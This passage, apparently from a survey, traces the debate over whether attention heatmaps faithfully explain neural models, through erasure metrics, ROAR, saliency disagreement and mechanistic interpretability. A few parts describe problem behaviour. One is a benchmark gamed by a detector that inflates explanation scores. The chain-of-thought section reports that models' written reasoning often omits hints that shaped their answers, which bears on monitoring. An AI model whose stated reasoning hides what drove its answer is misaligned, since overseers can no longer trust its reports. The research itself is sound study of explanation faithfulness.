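Jacovi and Goldberg argued that Jain and Wallace relied mainly on the prediction assumption, because they looked for different explanations of the same decision, one text at a time. They argued that Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, because their adversary was a second network that imitated the first. This diagnosis fits Wiegreffe and Pinter better than it fits Jain and Wallace, who kept each input fixed and overwrote the attention weights. Overwriting the weights arguably gave Jain and Wallace a slightly different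 model for each text, so the model assumption describes their search about as well as the prediction assumption does.

Both assumptions fail for two simple programs that mark a review as positive if it contains "funny" or "tender". Program A searches from the start of the review and program B from the end, and each stops at the first match. They give the same answer for every review. On "funny, tender, overlong", A reads only "funny", while B reads "overlong" and stops at "tender". A faithful heatmap would therefore highlight "funny" for A and "tender" for B. Under the model assumption, a method that produced these two heatmaps would count as unfaithful, although it described both programs correctly.

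Both programs check for either of two words, so they do the same thing at a coarse level of description, but a heatmap that highlights one word is a more detailed description. The example refutes only the half of the model assumption that says models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is the half Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary depends on. Models that reason in the same way should still make the same predictions, so if an explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, and its answers differ from the network's, it can't be fully faithful.

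Program A alone is a counterexample to the prediction assumption. If the review becomes "amusing, tender, overlong", A stops at "tender" instead. The input has hardly changed and the answer is the same, but a faithful heatmap must highlight a different word.

Ju and colleagues showed that this happens in trained networks too. They built a sentiment model in which an extractor selects about 20% of the words and a classifier receives only those. They searched for synonym replacements that would change the selection but not the prediction. When they replaced 10% of the words, they could make the new selection share no words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20%, the figure rose to 50.5%. An explanation that stayed the same for these pairs, as Hu and colleagues later wanted attention weights to do, would not have shown that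 the classifier had received different words.

Program A also violates the linearity assumption. Deleting only "funny" or only "tender" leaves the review positive, but deleting both makes it negative. How much either word matters depends on whether the other is there. An erasure test that removed only "funny" would reject a heatmap that correctly highlighted "funny" as the word on which A stopped.

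### Counterexamples and degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was *not* faithful, usually by finding a case where it failed. They argue that such a search will always succeed. An explanation is an approximation, so it leaves out some of what the model did. This means there are more ways of reasoning than explanations. By the pigeonhole principle, some different ways of reasoning must share an explanation, so the explanation and the reasoning must differ on some inputs. If every method fails in this sense, we learn very little from finding another failure.

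The pigeonhole argument proves less than Jacovi and Goldberg want. An explanation such as "the program stopped at 'funny'" can be true of two different ways of reasoning, so an explanation can leave out detail without being wrong. Their practical point is stronger. Networks behave so irregularly that people who looked for failures kept finding them, and Jacovi and Goldberg saw no reason to expect this to stop.

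Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing. A method could be graded for each model and task, since it might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for some kinds of question answering. It could also be graded for particular inputs, so that a user could trust the explanation of one decision even if the method sometimes fails on others. They wanted researchers to be able to call a method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, but left it to others to work out how.

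Jain and Wallace's results, which they reported for each dataset, were already closer to a graded verdict than their title suggests.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Jain and Wallace also belonged to the team that proposed the best-known way of putting a number on faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Overlap with those passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness they defined two separate scores. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the highlighted words, $x\setminus r$ the text without them, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability that the model gives to the label $j$ it originally predicted. Then

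$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the whole review, 0.35 with the highlighted words removed and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the model lost much of its evidence with the highlighted words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so those words were almost enough on their own. Despite the name, a *low* sufficiency score is the good result. (Tests of circuits later took much the same form, with parts of the network in place of words.)

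Attention gives every word a weight, so researchers have to choose how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the scores. The table shows comprehensiveness for the five datasets on which they used BERT. Their classifier passed BERT's vectors through a BiLSTM and then a single attention layer, so the weights again came from a layer on top of a recurrent network, not from BERT's own attention heads.

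| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention scored lower than gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, and on three of the five in the table it barely beat a random ranking. Yet on five of the seven it matched the passages people had marked better than the other methods did, which fits the suspicion that heatmaps were more plausible than faithful. Results were more mixed on sufficiency, where lower is better. On film reviews attention scored 0.097, close to LIME's 0.093 and far better than the 0.330 for random words, but on natural language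 inference it did worse than random.

LIME leads partly because it relies on altered texts, as the test does. Ju and colleagues showed how much this similarity matters by comparing three importance measures on a BERT sentiment classifier. When they deleted the words ranked most important, leave-one-out came first. When they replaced those words with others that BERT rated as likely, a measure that uses the same kind of replacement came first. The third measure, which replaces words with blank padding, came last in both comparisons but first when they padded out the unimportant words instead. An erasure score in effect compares one importance measure with another, so it shares some of the weakness of Jain and Wallace's correlations.

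Redundant evidence causes a different problem. For program A, removing "funny" leaves the answer unchanged, so a correct heatmap gets a comprehensiveness score of 0. An explanation scores higher if it lists all the evidence in the text, including evidence the model never used.

Averages can also hide errors of sign. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing the most highly weighted item in each input lowered the model's confidence, as a reader of the heatmap would expect. Confidence often rose instead, which means the item had counted against the prediction. The worst of the nine explanation methods were those that can't mark an item as negative, such as raw attention weights.

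DeYoung and colleagues broke one of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules by treating some models in their benchmark as "inherently faithful" without measuring their faithfulness. In these models, one part selects some words and another part makes the prediction from those words alone. The second part can't have used anything else, but the first part receives the whole text, so its selection could encode the answer, just as a BiLSTM's attention weights can. DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

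### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all erasure tests is that a text with its most important words removed is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the odd input rather than the missing information.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect in an image classifier. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour cut the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network couldn't handle the damaged images.

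They therefore proposed retraining the network before drawing conclusions. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes an explanation's highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains new networks from scratch, and compares their accuracy with the accuracy after random removal. Gradients and two other common methods had seemed to work without retraining, but under ROAR they did no better than random removal, and often worse.

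Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, testing it on the type of BiLSTM Jain and Wallace had used and on several of their datasets. They added a step to deal with redundancy, because a model can still recognise the sentiment of "The movie is great. I really liked it" after "great" is masked. They masked a tenth of the words, retrained the model, recomputed the importance scores, and repeated this until every word was masked. Their summary score is 0% if the ranking is no better than random and 100% if masking the first few words in the ranking lowers performance as much as masking everything.

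| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Type of anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Film review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |

Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. This is the kind of grading by task that Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for, and attention does rather well. It did best on the diabetes records, as the earlier experiments suggested it might. It also scored higher than plain gradients on all eight datasets that Madsen and colleagues tested, although some of the differences are well within the margin of error. On the IMDB reviews, gradients were hardly better than random, so the modest correlation that Jain and Wallace found there between attention and gradients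 may be due as much to gradients as to attention.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of retraining, which is that the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests share this weakness. ROAR also scores accuracy against the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against, and the labels can leak into the masked texts. If an explanation leads to masking "bad" only in negative reviews, then any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues point out that such leaks can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is.

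A more recent criticism is that the shape of what is removed can affect the ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps of image classifiers before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet one kind of blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. This is probably because blurred maps lead the test to remove solid patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. They did not test text, where it is less clear what would correspond to a blur.

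In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the original objection was badly put. When a given trained network's confidence falls, the cause is clear, since someone replaced the words. But they argue that the network never learned how to handle such inputs, so its response depends on things like the random seed. Suppose BERT is trained to label single words, and someone measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask. Every score then depends on how BERT responds to a lone mask, which it never saw in training. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, but these scores partly reflect its initial weights.

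Their remedy was to add copies of the training texts with most of the words removed at random, so that the finished model could handle such texts. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also lowered the scores of explanations. For LIME on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 on a scale of 100. Much of the higher score had presumably come from the ordinary model's erratic response to unnatural inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extended the approach to any share of missing words and added a statistical check that the masked texts were no longer unusual inputs for the model. Neither method needs retraining for each test, but neither works on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

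The weakness is also easy to exploit. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a second BERT to recognise whether a text was complete or cut down. For complete texts, they returned the original model's output, and for cut-down ones they returned whatever confidence would raise the score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and heatmaps stayed the same. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME had scored without the trick. This matters even if nobody cheats, because it shows that the score can change greatly while nothing changes on the texts people want explained.

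### Randomised models

Research on image models had meanwhile produced a check that required much less work. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should look different if the network had learned nothing. In one test, they replaced the learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the importance maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

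Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, produced maps that barely changed when the network's parameters were randomized. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Some other maps still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network was randomized, although the signs of their scores had changed completely. People who judged such maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for explanations of what the network had learned.

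The randomisation check can only rule methods out, and it may not do even that reliably. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. When a picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Attention weights come directly from learned parameters, so they would presumably also change under randomisation. But a heatmap that depends on the model can still mislead people about which words the model used.

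### The resulting norms

The norms below come partly from the attention dispute and partly from the work on image models.

| Norm | Source |
|---|---|
| Say whether you are testing faithfulness or plausibility | Jacovi and Goldberg |
| Keep human ratings and correct labels out of tests of faithfulness | Jacovi and Goldberg |
| Check that the task needs attention, using uniform weights as a baseline | Wiegreffe and Pinter |
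| Measure how much the weights vary between random seeds | Wiegreffe and Pinter |
| Consider only alternative weights that a trained network can produce | Wiegreffe and Pinter |
| Compare the explanation with a random ranking | Serrano and Smith; Hooker and colleagues |
| Test the model both without the highlighted words and with only those words | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Make sure that altered inputs resemble the training data | Hooker and colleagues; Hase and colleagues |
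| Check that the explanation changes when the model's parameters are random | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Report a degree of faithfulness for each model and task | Jacovi and Goldberg |

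## How the dispute ended and how it is retold, 2020 to 2026

By late 2020 researchers had better ways to test attention heatmaps, and some had begun to ask why anyone needed the heatmaps. Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova of Google raised this question in *The elephant in the interpretability room* in October 2020. They observed that papers on attention as explanation often left unclear what the explanation was for and who would use it. Usually the implied goal was to find out which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user was a developer who needed a faithful account of the model. Saliency methods, their term for feature importance measures such as gradients and erasure, exist for this purpose. Once the goal and the user are clear, they write, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention".

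Their main reason is that saliency methods typically cover the whole computation from the input word to the output. An attention weight covers only one step in the middle, when the encoder may already have mixed information from different words. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Even for translation, where attention heatmaps were first used, they cite a 2019 result by Ding and colleagues that saliency methods match words to their translations better than attention does.

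Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could have used the gradients themselves. This criticism is weaker against Jain and Wallace, who had said they didn't regard gradients as ground truth.

Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods but endorse none in particular. They distinguish between measuring how sensitive a model's score is to an input and measuring how much that input contributed to the score. Suppose the score is $2a+10b$, with $a=3$ and $b=0.1$. The gradients are 2 and 10, so the score is more sensitive to $b$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 and 1, so $a$ contributed more to this particular score. Both measurements are correct, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders.

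Bastings and Filippova concede that some saliency methods are unreliable, that erasure creates unnatural inputs, and that a list of word scores explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense. They also say, in a section titled "Attention is not not interesting", that their criticism does not apply to research on what attention does inside a model.

### Disagreement among saliency methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two methods disagreed if they picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs.

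Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several kinds of model, including an LSTM (a recurrent network) that sorts news texts by topic. They took the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text, and compared these lists for each pair of methods. Two of their scores were feature agreement, the share of those words that appear in both lists, and rank agreement, which counts a word only if it has the same position in both. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

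That figure exaggerates the disagreement because the measure is so strict. If one list is the other shifted down by one place, the two share ten of their 11 words but have a rank agreement of zero. Feature agreement is easier to interpret. Two random rankings of a 44-word text would score 0.25 on average, and one of the better-matched pairs, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, scored 0.61. So there was real disagreement even between closely related methods.

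For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and a similar method, KernelSHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when compared patch by patch, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. The explanations were for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

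Because of this disagreement, a developer who follows Bastings and Filippova's advice still has to choose a method, with little to guide the choice. The disagreement doesn't show that the six methods are wrong, since methods that measure different things ought to disagree sometimes. It also doesn't support attention, which was not among the six. Direct comparisons with attention are mixed, so a method designed to find the important words doesn't necessarily find them better than attention does. Attention did worse than LIME in DeYoung and colleagues' erasure tests but better than plain gradients in Madsen and colleagues' retraining tests.

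Disagreement among saliency methods is a more serious problem for Jain and Wallace's correlation test. *Order in the Court* (2021) found low agreement among newer methods too, particularly for a transformer and for tasks with two texts, and concluded that methods should not be judged by whether they agree with each other. The correlation test was the part of the critique that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted, so later work cast doubt on the main point the two sides had agreed on.

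*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models so that different explanation methods would agree about them. This spares users conflicting explanations, but once agreement is a training target, it is no longer much evidence that any of the explanations is faithful.

### A review and a mathematical analysis

In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the work that built on the exchange and concluded that the debate was still going on. They complained that researchers in different areas, and sometimes in the same one, did not cite each other, and that most had tested only one or two tasks of their own choosing. Three years after the critiques, most of the evidence still came from networks other than transformers. The review's table lists a type of model for 22 studies, and only nine of these include a transformer.

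Bibal and colleagues gave two replies to Bastings and Filippova. The first was that models learn attention anyway because it improves their performance, so it would be useful if it could also serve as an explanation. The second was that the debate had prompted researchers to look for ways of making attention more faithful. The first reply gives a reason to want attention to work as an explanation, but no reason to think it does. The second is stronger, because some of the modified networks did depend more on their attention weights, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an ordinary network.

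They also found that the answer depends on the task. Attention seemed to give good explanations for syntax, because particular heads in BERT and GPT-2 (another transformer) follow relations such as the one between a verb and its object. However, Bibal and colleagues call this a global explanation, a description of how a model behaves in general, while the dispute had mainly been about local explanations, which account for a single decision.

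One solution they favor is supervised attention, in which a network learns to put its attention weights on the words that people consider important. This can improve accuracy, and users accept the resulting heatmaps more readily, but it seems misguided as a way to get faithful explanations. Pruthi and colleagues had added a training penalty that moved attention weight away from gendered words, and the models kept using those words even though the heatmaps no longer highlighted them. Supervised attention puts the same kind of pressure on the weights, though for a better purpose, so a heatmap trained to match human judgement will look convincing whether or not the model reasons that way.

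Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical objection by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), who argue that attention weights can't causally explain a model's behaviour because nobody can isolate them from the model's other components. This is a serious difficulty for transformers, since a change in one layer alters everything after it. But the objection is too strong for the classifiers in the original dispute. The attention layer comes almost last in those models, and Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed.

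Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, thought that neither side had given its position a solid theoretical foundation. They therefore worked out exactly what several methods compute for a small model. It has one layer of attention with several heads, and it labels a text as positive if its score is above zero. The formulas are simplest with a single head. Let $c_t$ be the contribution of word $t$, so that the score is $f=\sum_t\alpha_tc_t$, just as in the three-word review "funny, tender, overlong". The gradient of the score with respect to the word's embedding $e_t$ is then

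$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\Big[W_v^\top w+\frac{c_t-f}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^\top q\Big].$$

Here $W_v$ produces the vectors that the head averages, and $w$ turns their average into the score. $W_k$ produces the keys, of length $d$, that the head compares with its query $q$. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's content with its weight fixed, and the second is the effect of changing its weight.

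The first term is the same for every word. Freezing the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, removes the second term and makes the size of the gradient exactly proportional to the attention weight. The two rankings would then be identical and Kendall's $\tau$ would be 1, whether or not the heatmap was a good explanation. With several heads the match is no longer exact, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that it may not hold in deeper models.

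Their second theorem concerns LIME, whose simple model is a linear one. For long texts in which no word repeats, the coefficient that LIME gives to word $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac32\big(\alpha_tc_t-\alpha_t'c_t'\big),$$

where $\alpha_t'$ and $c_t'$ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a deleted word. Three words are far too few for the theorem, but they show what the formula means. If the placeholder contributes nothing, "funny", "tender" and "overlong" get coefficients of 2.4, 0.3 and −0.15. LIME distinguishes "tender" from "overlong" although their attention weights are equal, because it reflects weight multiplied by content.

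Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights alone. This is convincing for their model, because an attention weight doesn't account for the final layer, which may cancel a word's influence completely. But the model has no recurrent encoder, so the theorems don't cover the mixing of words that caused much of the trouble in BiLSTMs. It also lacks the many layers of a real transformer.

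### How later papers tell the story

Researchers mostly moved on from the dispute without settling it. The two sides were close to agreement on BiLSTM classifiers by the end of 2019, but later researchers disagreed about whether the broader argument was over. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, called it "still ongoing", and Lopardo and colleagues wrote a year later that the "debate rages on". Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, still described it as a debate in a version of their survey that covers papers up to 2025. By then, others were reporting a consensus or a resolution.

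In the physics paper *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, Zhang and von Delft (2025) acknowledge the controversy but write that "consensus remains" that attention maps provide at least *an* explanation of a model's inner workings. They cite only Wiegreffe and Pinter for this claim. Their wording echoes that rebuttal, but Wiegreffe and Pinter used it to argue that an explanation needn't be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter reported no consensus, and for two of their six datasets they conceded that attention was not an explanation.

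Zhang and von Delft trained a small transformer to sort simulated snapshots of electrons on an 8 × 8 grid into nine combinations of temperature and doping (the share of electrons removed). They used attention rollout to read its attention weights as the probabilities of jumps between sites on the grid. They were more careful in practice than the sentence about consensus suggests. They compared the model with a version whose attention was fixed in advance, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter recommended, and the learned attention did better. They also state that their reading reduces to standard rollout only if the model passes vectors along unchanged, which it generally doesn't. But only about one training run in seven produced a top-performing model, so it would matter a great deal whether the attention maps of different runs agree.

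This is one clear case of attention maps still being used as explanations in an applied field, and Zhang and von Delft cite ten other papers for the practice of treating attention weights as importance. Chaszczewicz notes that explanation methods in general are still being considered in medicine despite their known limits, and that clinicians in one survey saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions. These scattered examples show that the practice survives, but not how common it is.

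*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) presents the dispute and its resolution as steady progress. In this account, researchers first trusted heatmaps, and critics showed that this was a mistake. Wiegreffe and Pinter then resolved the contradiction by separating plausible from faithful explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg turned faithfulness into testable criteria. Researchers later applied these ideas by removing attention heads from transformers and observing the effect.

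Kadem and Zheng's account differs from the original papers in several places. They credit Jacovi and Goldberg with defining faithfulness by comprehensiveness, sufficiency and invariance, but DeYoung and colleagues defined the first two in 2019. Invariance, the requirement that models with the same behaviour get the same explanation, resembles one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg listed without endorsing. Kadem and Zheng also criticize Jacovi and Goldberg for holding another assumption from that list, that each component contributes independently.

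Wiegreffe and Pinter did use the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. But Kadem and Zheng also attribute to them the argument that causal intervention is necessary, which is nearly the reverse of what happened. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace had intervened on the weights, and in their own four tests they trained new networks instead. Kadem and Zheng's main example of researchers applying these ideas is also too early. It is a 2019 study of head removal by Michel and colleagues, published the year before Jacovi and Goldberg's paper. Kadem and Zheng also place the critiques after studies of heads in BERT, so a reader would naturally but wrongly assume that the critics had tested transformers.

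More careful accounts contain smaller errors. Chaszczewicz writes that all the early papers evaluated a single type of task, although Jain and Wallace had included question answering and natural language inference. Lopardo and colleagues seem to credit two studies of BERT with finding that adversarially trained attention weights performed poorly as guides, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found this, using BiLSTMs.

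These few papers can't show how a whole field remembers the dispute, but they make similar errors. They repeat the titles and slogans but tend to leave out the type of network, the differences between tasks and the concessions on both sides. People also remember the half of the dispute that suits their own method. Physicists who wanted to read attention maps used the rebuttal to justify doing so, and reviewers who favor intervention used the critiques to argue for it.

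### The same argument about written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2025, has a title like Jain and Wallace's but is about the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. As with Jain and Wallace's paper, the claim is milder than the title. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that this text isn't enough to explain what a model did without further checks, and they recommend that people keep using it for communication and monitoring.

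Barez and colleagues also measured how common the practice was by having GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

Much of their evidence comes from tests in which researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions it. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, though they do not claim that written reasoning is always faithful. They sampled many answers to each question from three small models and checked whether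 any mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples. When the hint was hidden in the formatting or in metadata, extra samples hardly helped.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Barez and colleagues count completeness as a requirement of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it as a separate property. The sampling result shows that a model can mention the hint, but this is limited reassurance because someone who relies on an explanation usually reads only one sample.

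## What mechanistic interpretability took over, 2021 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability began with image classifiers, not language models. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 for a series of web articles by OpenAI researchers, who were trying to work out from a vision network's parameters what its parts compute. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods for images, which studies such as Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation checks had increasingly called into question. The dispute over attention therefore seems to have had no part in founding the field. The dispute became relevant in 2021, when researchers from the series had moved to Anthropic and begun to study transformers. Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote this history, also took part in the dispute as a co-author of Wiegreffe and Pinter.

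### What the papers cite

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the field its main tools for language models. Their paper includes a discussion headed "Criticism of Attention as Explanation" and cites Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter. They call the critiques important and offer their own theory as a way to tell when an attention pattern (a head's table of weights) misleads and when a reader can take it at face value. They also show heatmaps that multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, a method they credit Kobayashi and colleagues with recently introducing.

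The documented borrowings from the attention dispute are limited to a warning and a correction. Elhage and colleagues did not adopt the tests that Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed, such as retraining with uniform weights or comparing random seeds.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still warns that attention patterns can often mislead, citing Jain and Wallace as well as Pruthi and colleagues. The warning comes in a passage about attention heads in transformers, which Jain and Wallace had not tested. Pruthi and colleagues had included BERT, so the warning has some support, but the paper does not cite the rebuttal alongside it.

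Despite a few citations, the two groups may not have generally read each other's work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many mechanistic researchers came to the field from outside NLP, often because they worried about existential risk from AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums. Popular reading lists for the field began with work from 2021 or 2022. When these researchers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also records the reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

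Saphra and Wiegreffe tell this part of the story from the NLP side and rely heavily on social media posts for it. Elhage and colleagues are also a partial counterexample to the complaint, since they acknowledged earlier work on attention heads and wrote that most of their mathematical observations weren't new. The complaint probably fits later papers better.

Some newer reviews simplify the field's history. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the field as a response to the limits of saliency maps, probes and attention heatmaps. They correctly say that a heatmap shows where information may flow, but not always what the information is, how the model transforms it, or whether the prediction depends on it. However, their account makes the dispute over attention look like one of the field's causes, when its researchers mostly took up the problem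 after they had already started their work.

### Where a head reads from and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer as a set of running vectors, one for each token, to which every attention head adds its output. They call these vectors the residual stream. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, then, leaving out a scaling factor, one head adds

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\big(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j\big)$$

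at position $i$. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the weights, so they determine where the head reads from. $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit.

Suppose two heads at the end of a sentence each give "Mary" a weight of 0.8. At a weight of 1, the first head's OV circuit would add 5 to the model's score for "Mary" as the next word, and the second head's would subtract 5. The heads therefore contribute +4 and −4, although their heatmaps are identical. As in the three-word review, each contribution is the product of weight and content, but this is harder to see in a transformer because the content is a vector whose effect depends on every later component that uses it.

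Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the length of the vectors a head passes along. In models with a single layer, Elhage and colleagues could trace the effect of those vectors on the output. They multiplied the OV circuit by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the one that turns vectors into scores for the next token. The resulting table shows how much each token, if the head reads from it, raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The table is exact, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens it has some 2.5 billion entries for each head, too many for anyone to read in full.

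These tables also explained some odd mistakes. A head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" reads from "keep" and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit depends only on the word it reads from, so the head raises both scores whether the current word is "in" or "at". It therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. A heatmap would show the weight on "keep" in all four cases, but not that two of them are errors.

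Elhage and colleagues study the OV circuit separately by running the model once, saving its attention weights, and treating them as constants. Jain and Wallace had frozen attention in a similar way when computing gradients. In an attention-only transformer, fixing the weights makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens, so the contributions of individual tokens add up. The method does not explain why the weights have the values they do.

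That question becomes pressing with two layers, where one head can affect where another reads from. The main example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", it predicts "B" in two steps:

1. At each position, a head in the first layer reads from the previous token and records what it was. The vector at "B" now carries the information "the token before this was A".
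2. At the second "A", the induction head looks for a position with exactly that record. It finds "B" and copies it.

To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so it couldn't rely on which words usually go together. The heads still attended to the right positions.

They describe the induction head's attention pattern as very informative, since it often shows which earlier token the model is about to repeat. The first-layer head's pattern is almost uninformative, because it points to the previous token everywhere. The earlier "A" is essential to the match, but it gets little weight in the induction head's pattern. Its gradient may be small too, since a softmax weight close to 1 hardly responds to a small change. In a case like this, attention could agree with gradients, as Jain and Wallace had asked, while both gave a low score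 to the same essential word.

These findings all came from models with at most two layers. The models had no multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Even for these small models, the first account was slightly too simple. Olah later reported that a software bug had affected one diagram, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that reads from several preceding tokens.

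### Removing heads and patching activations

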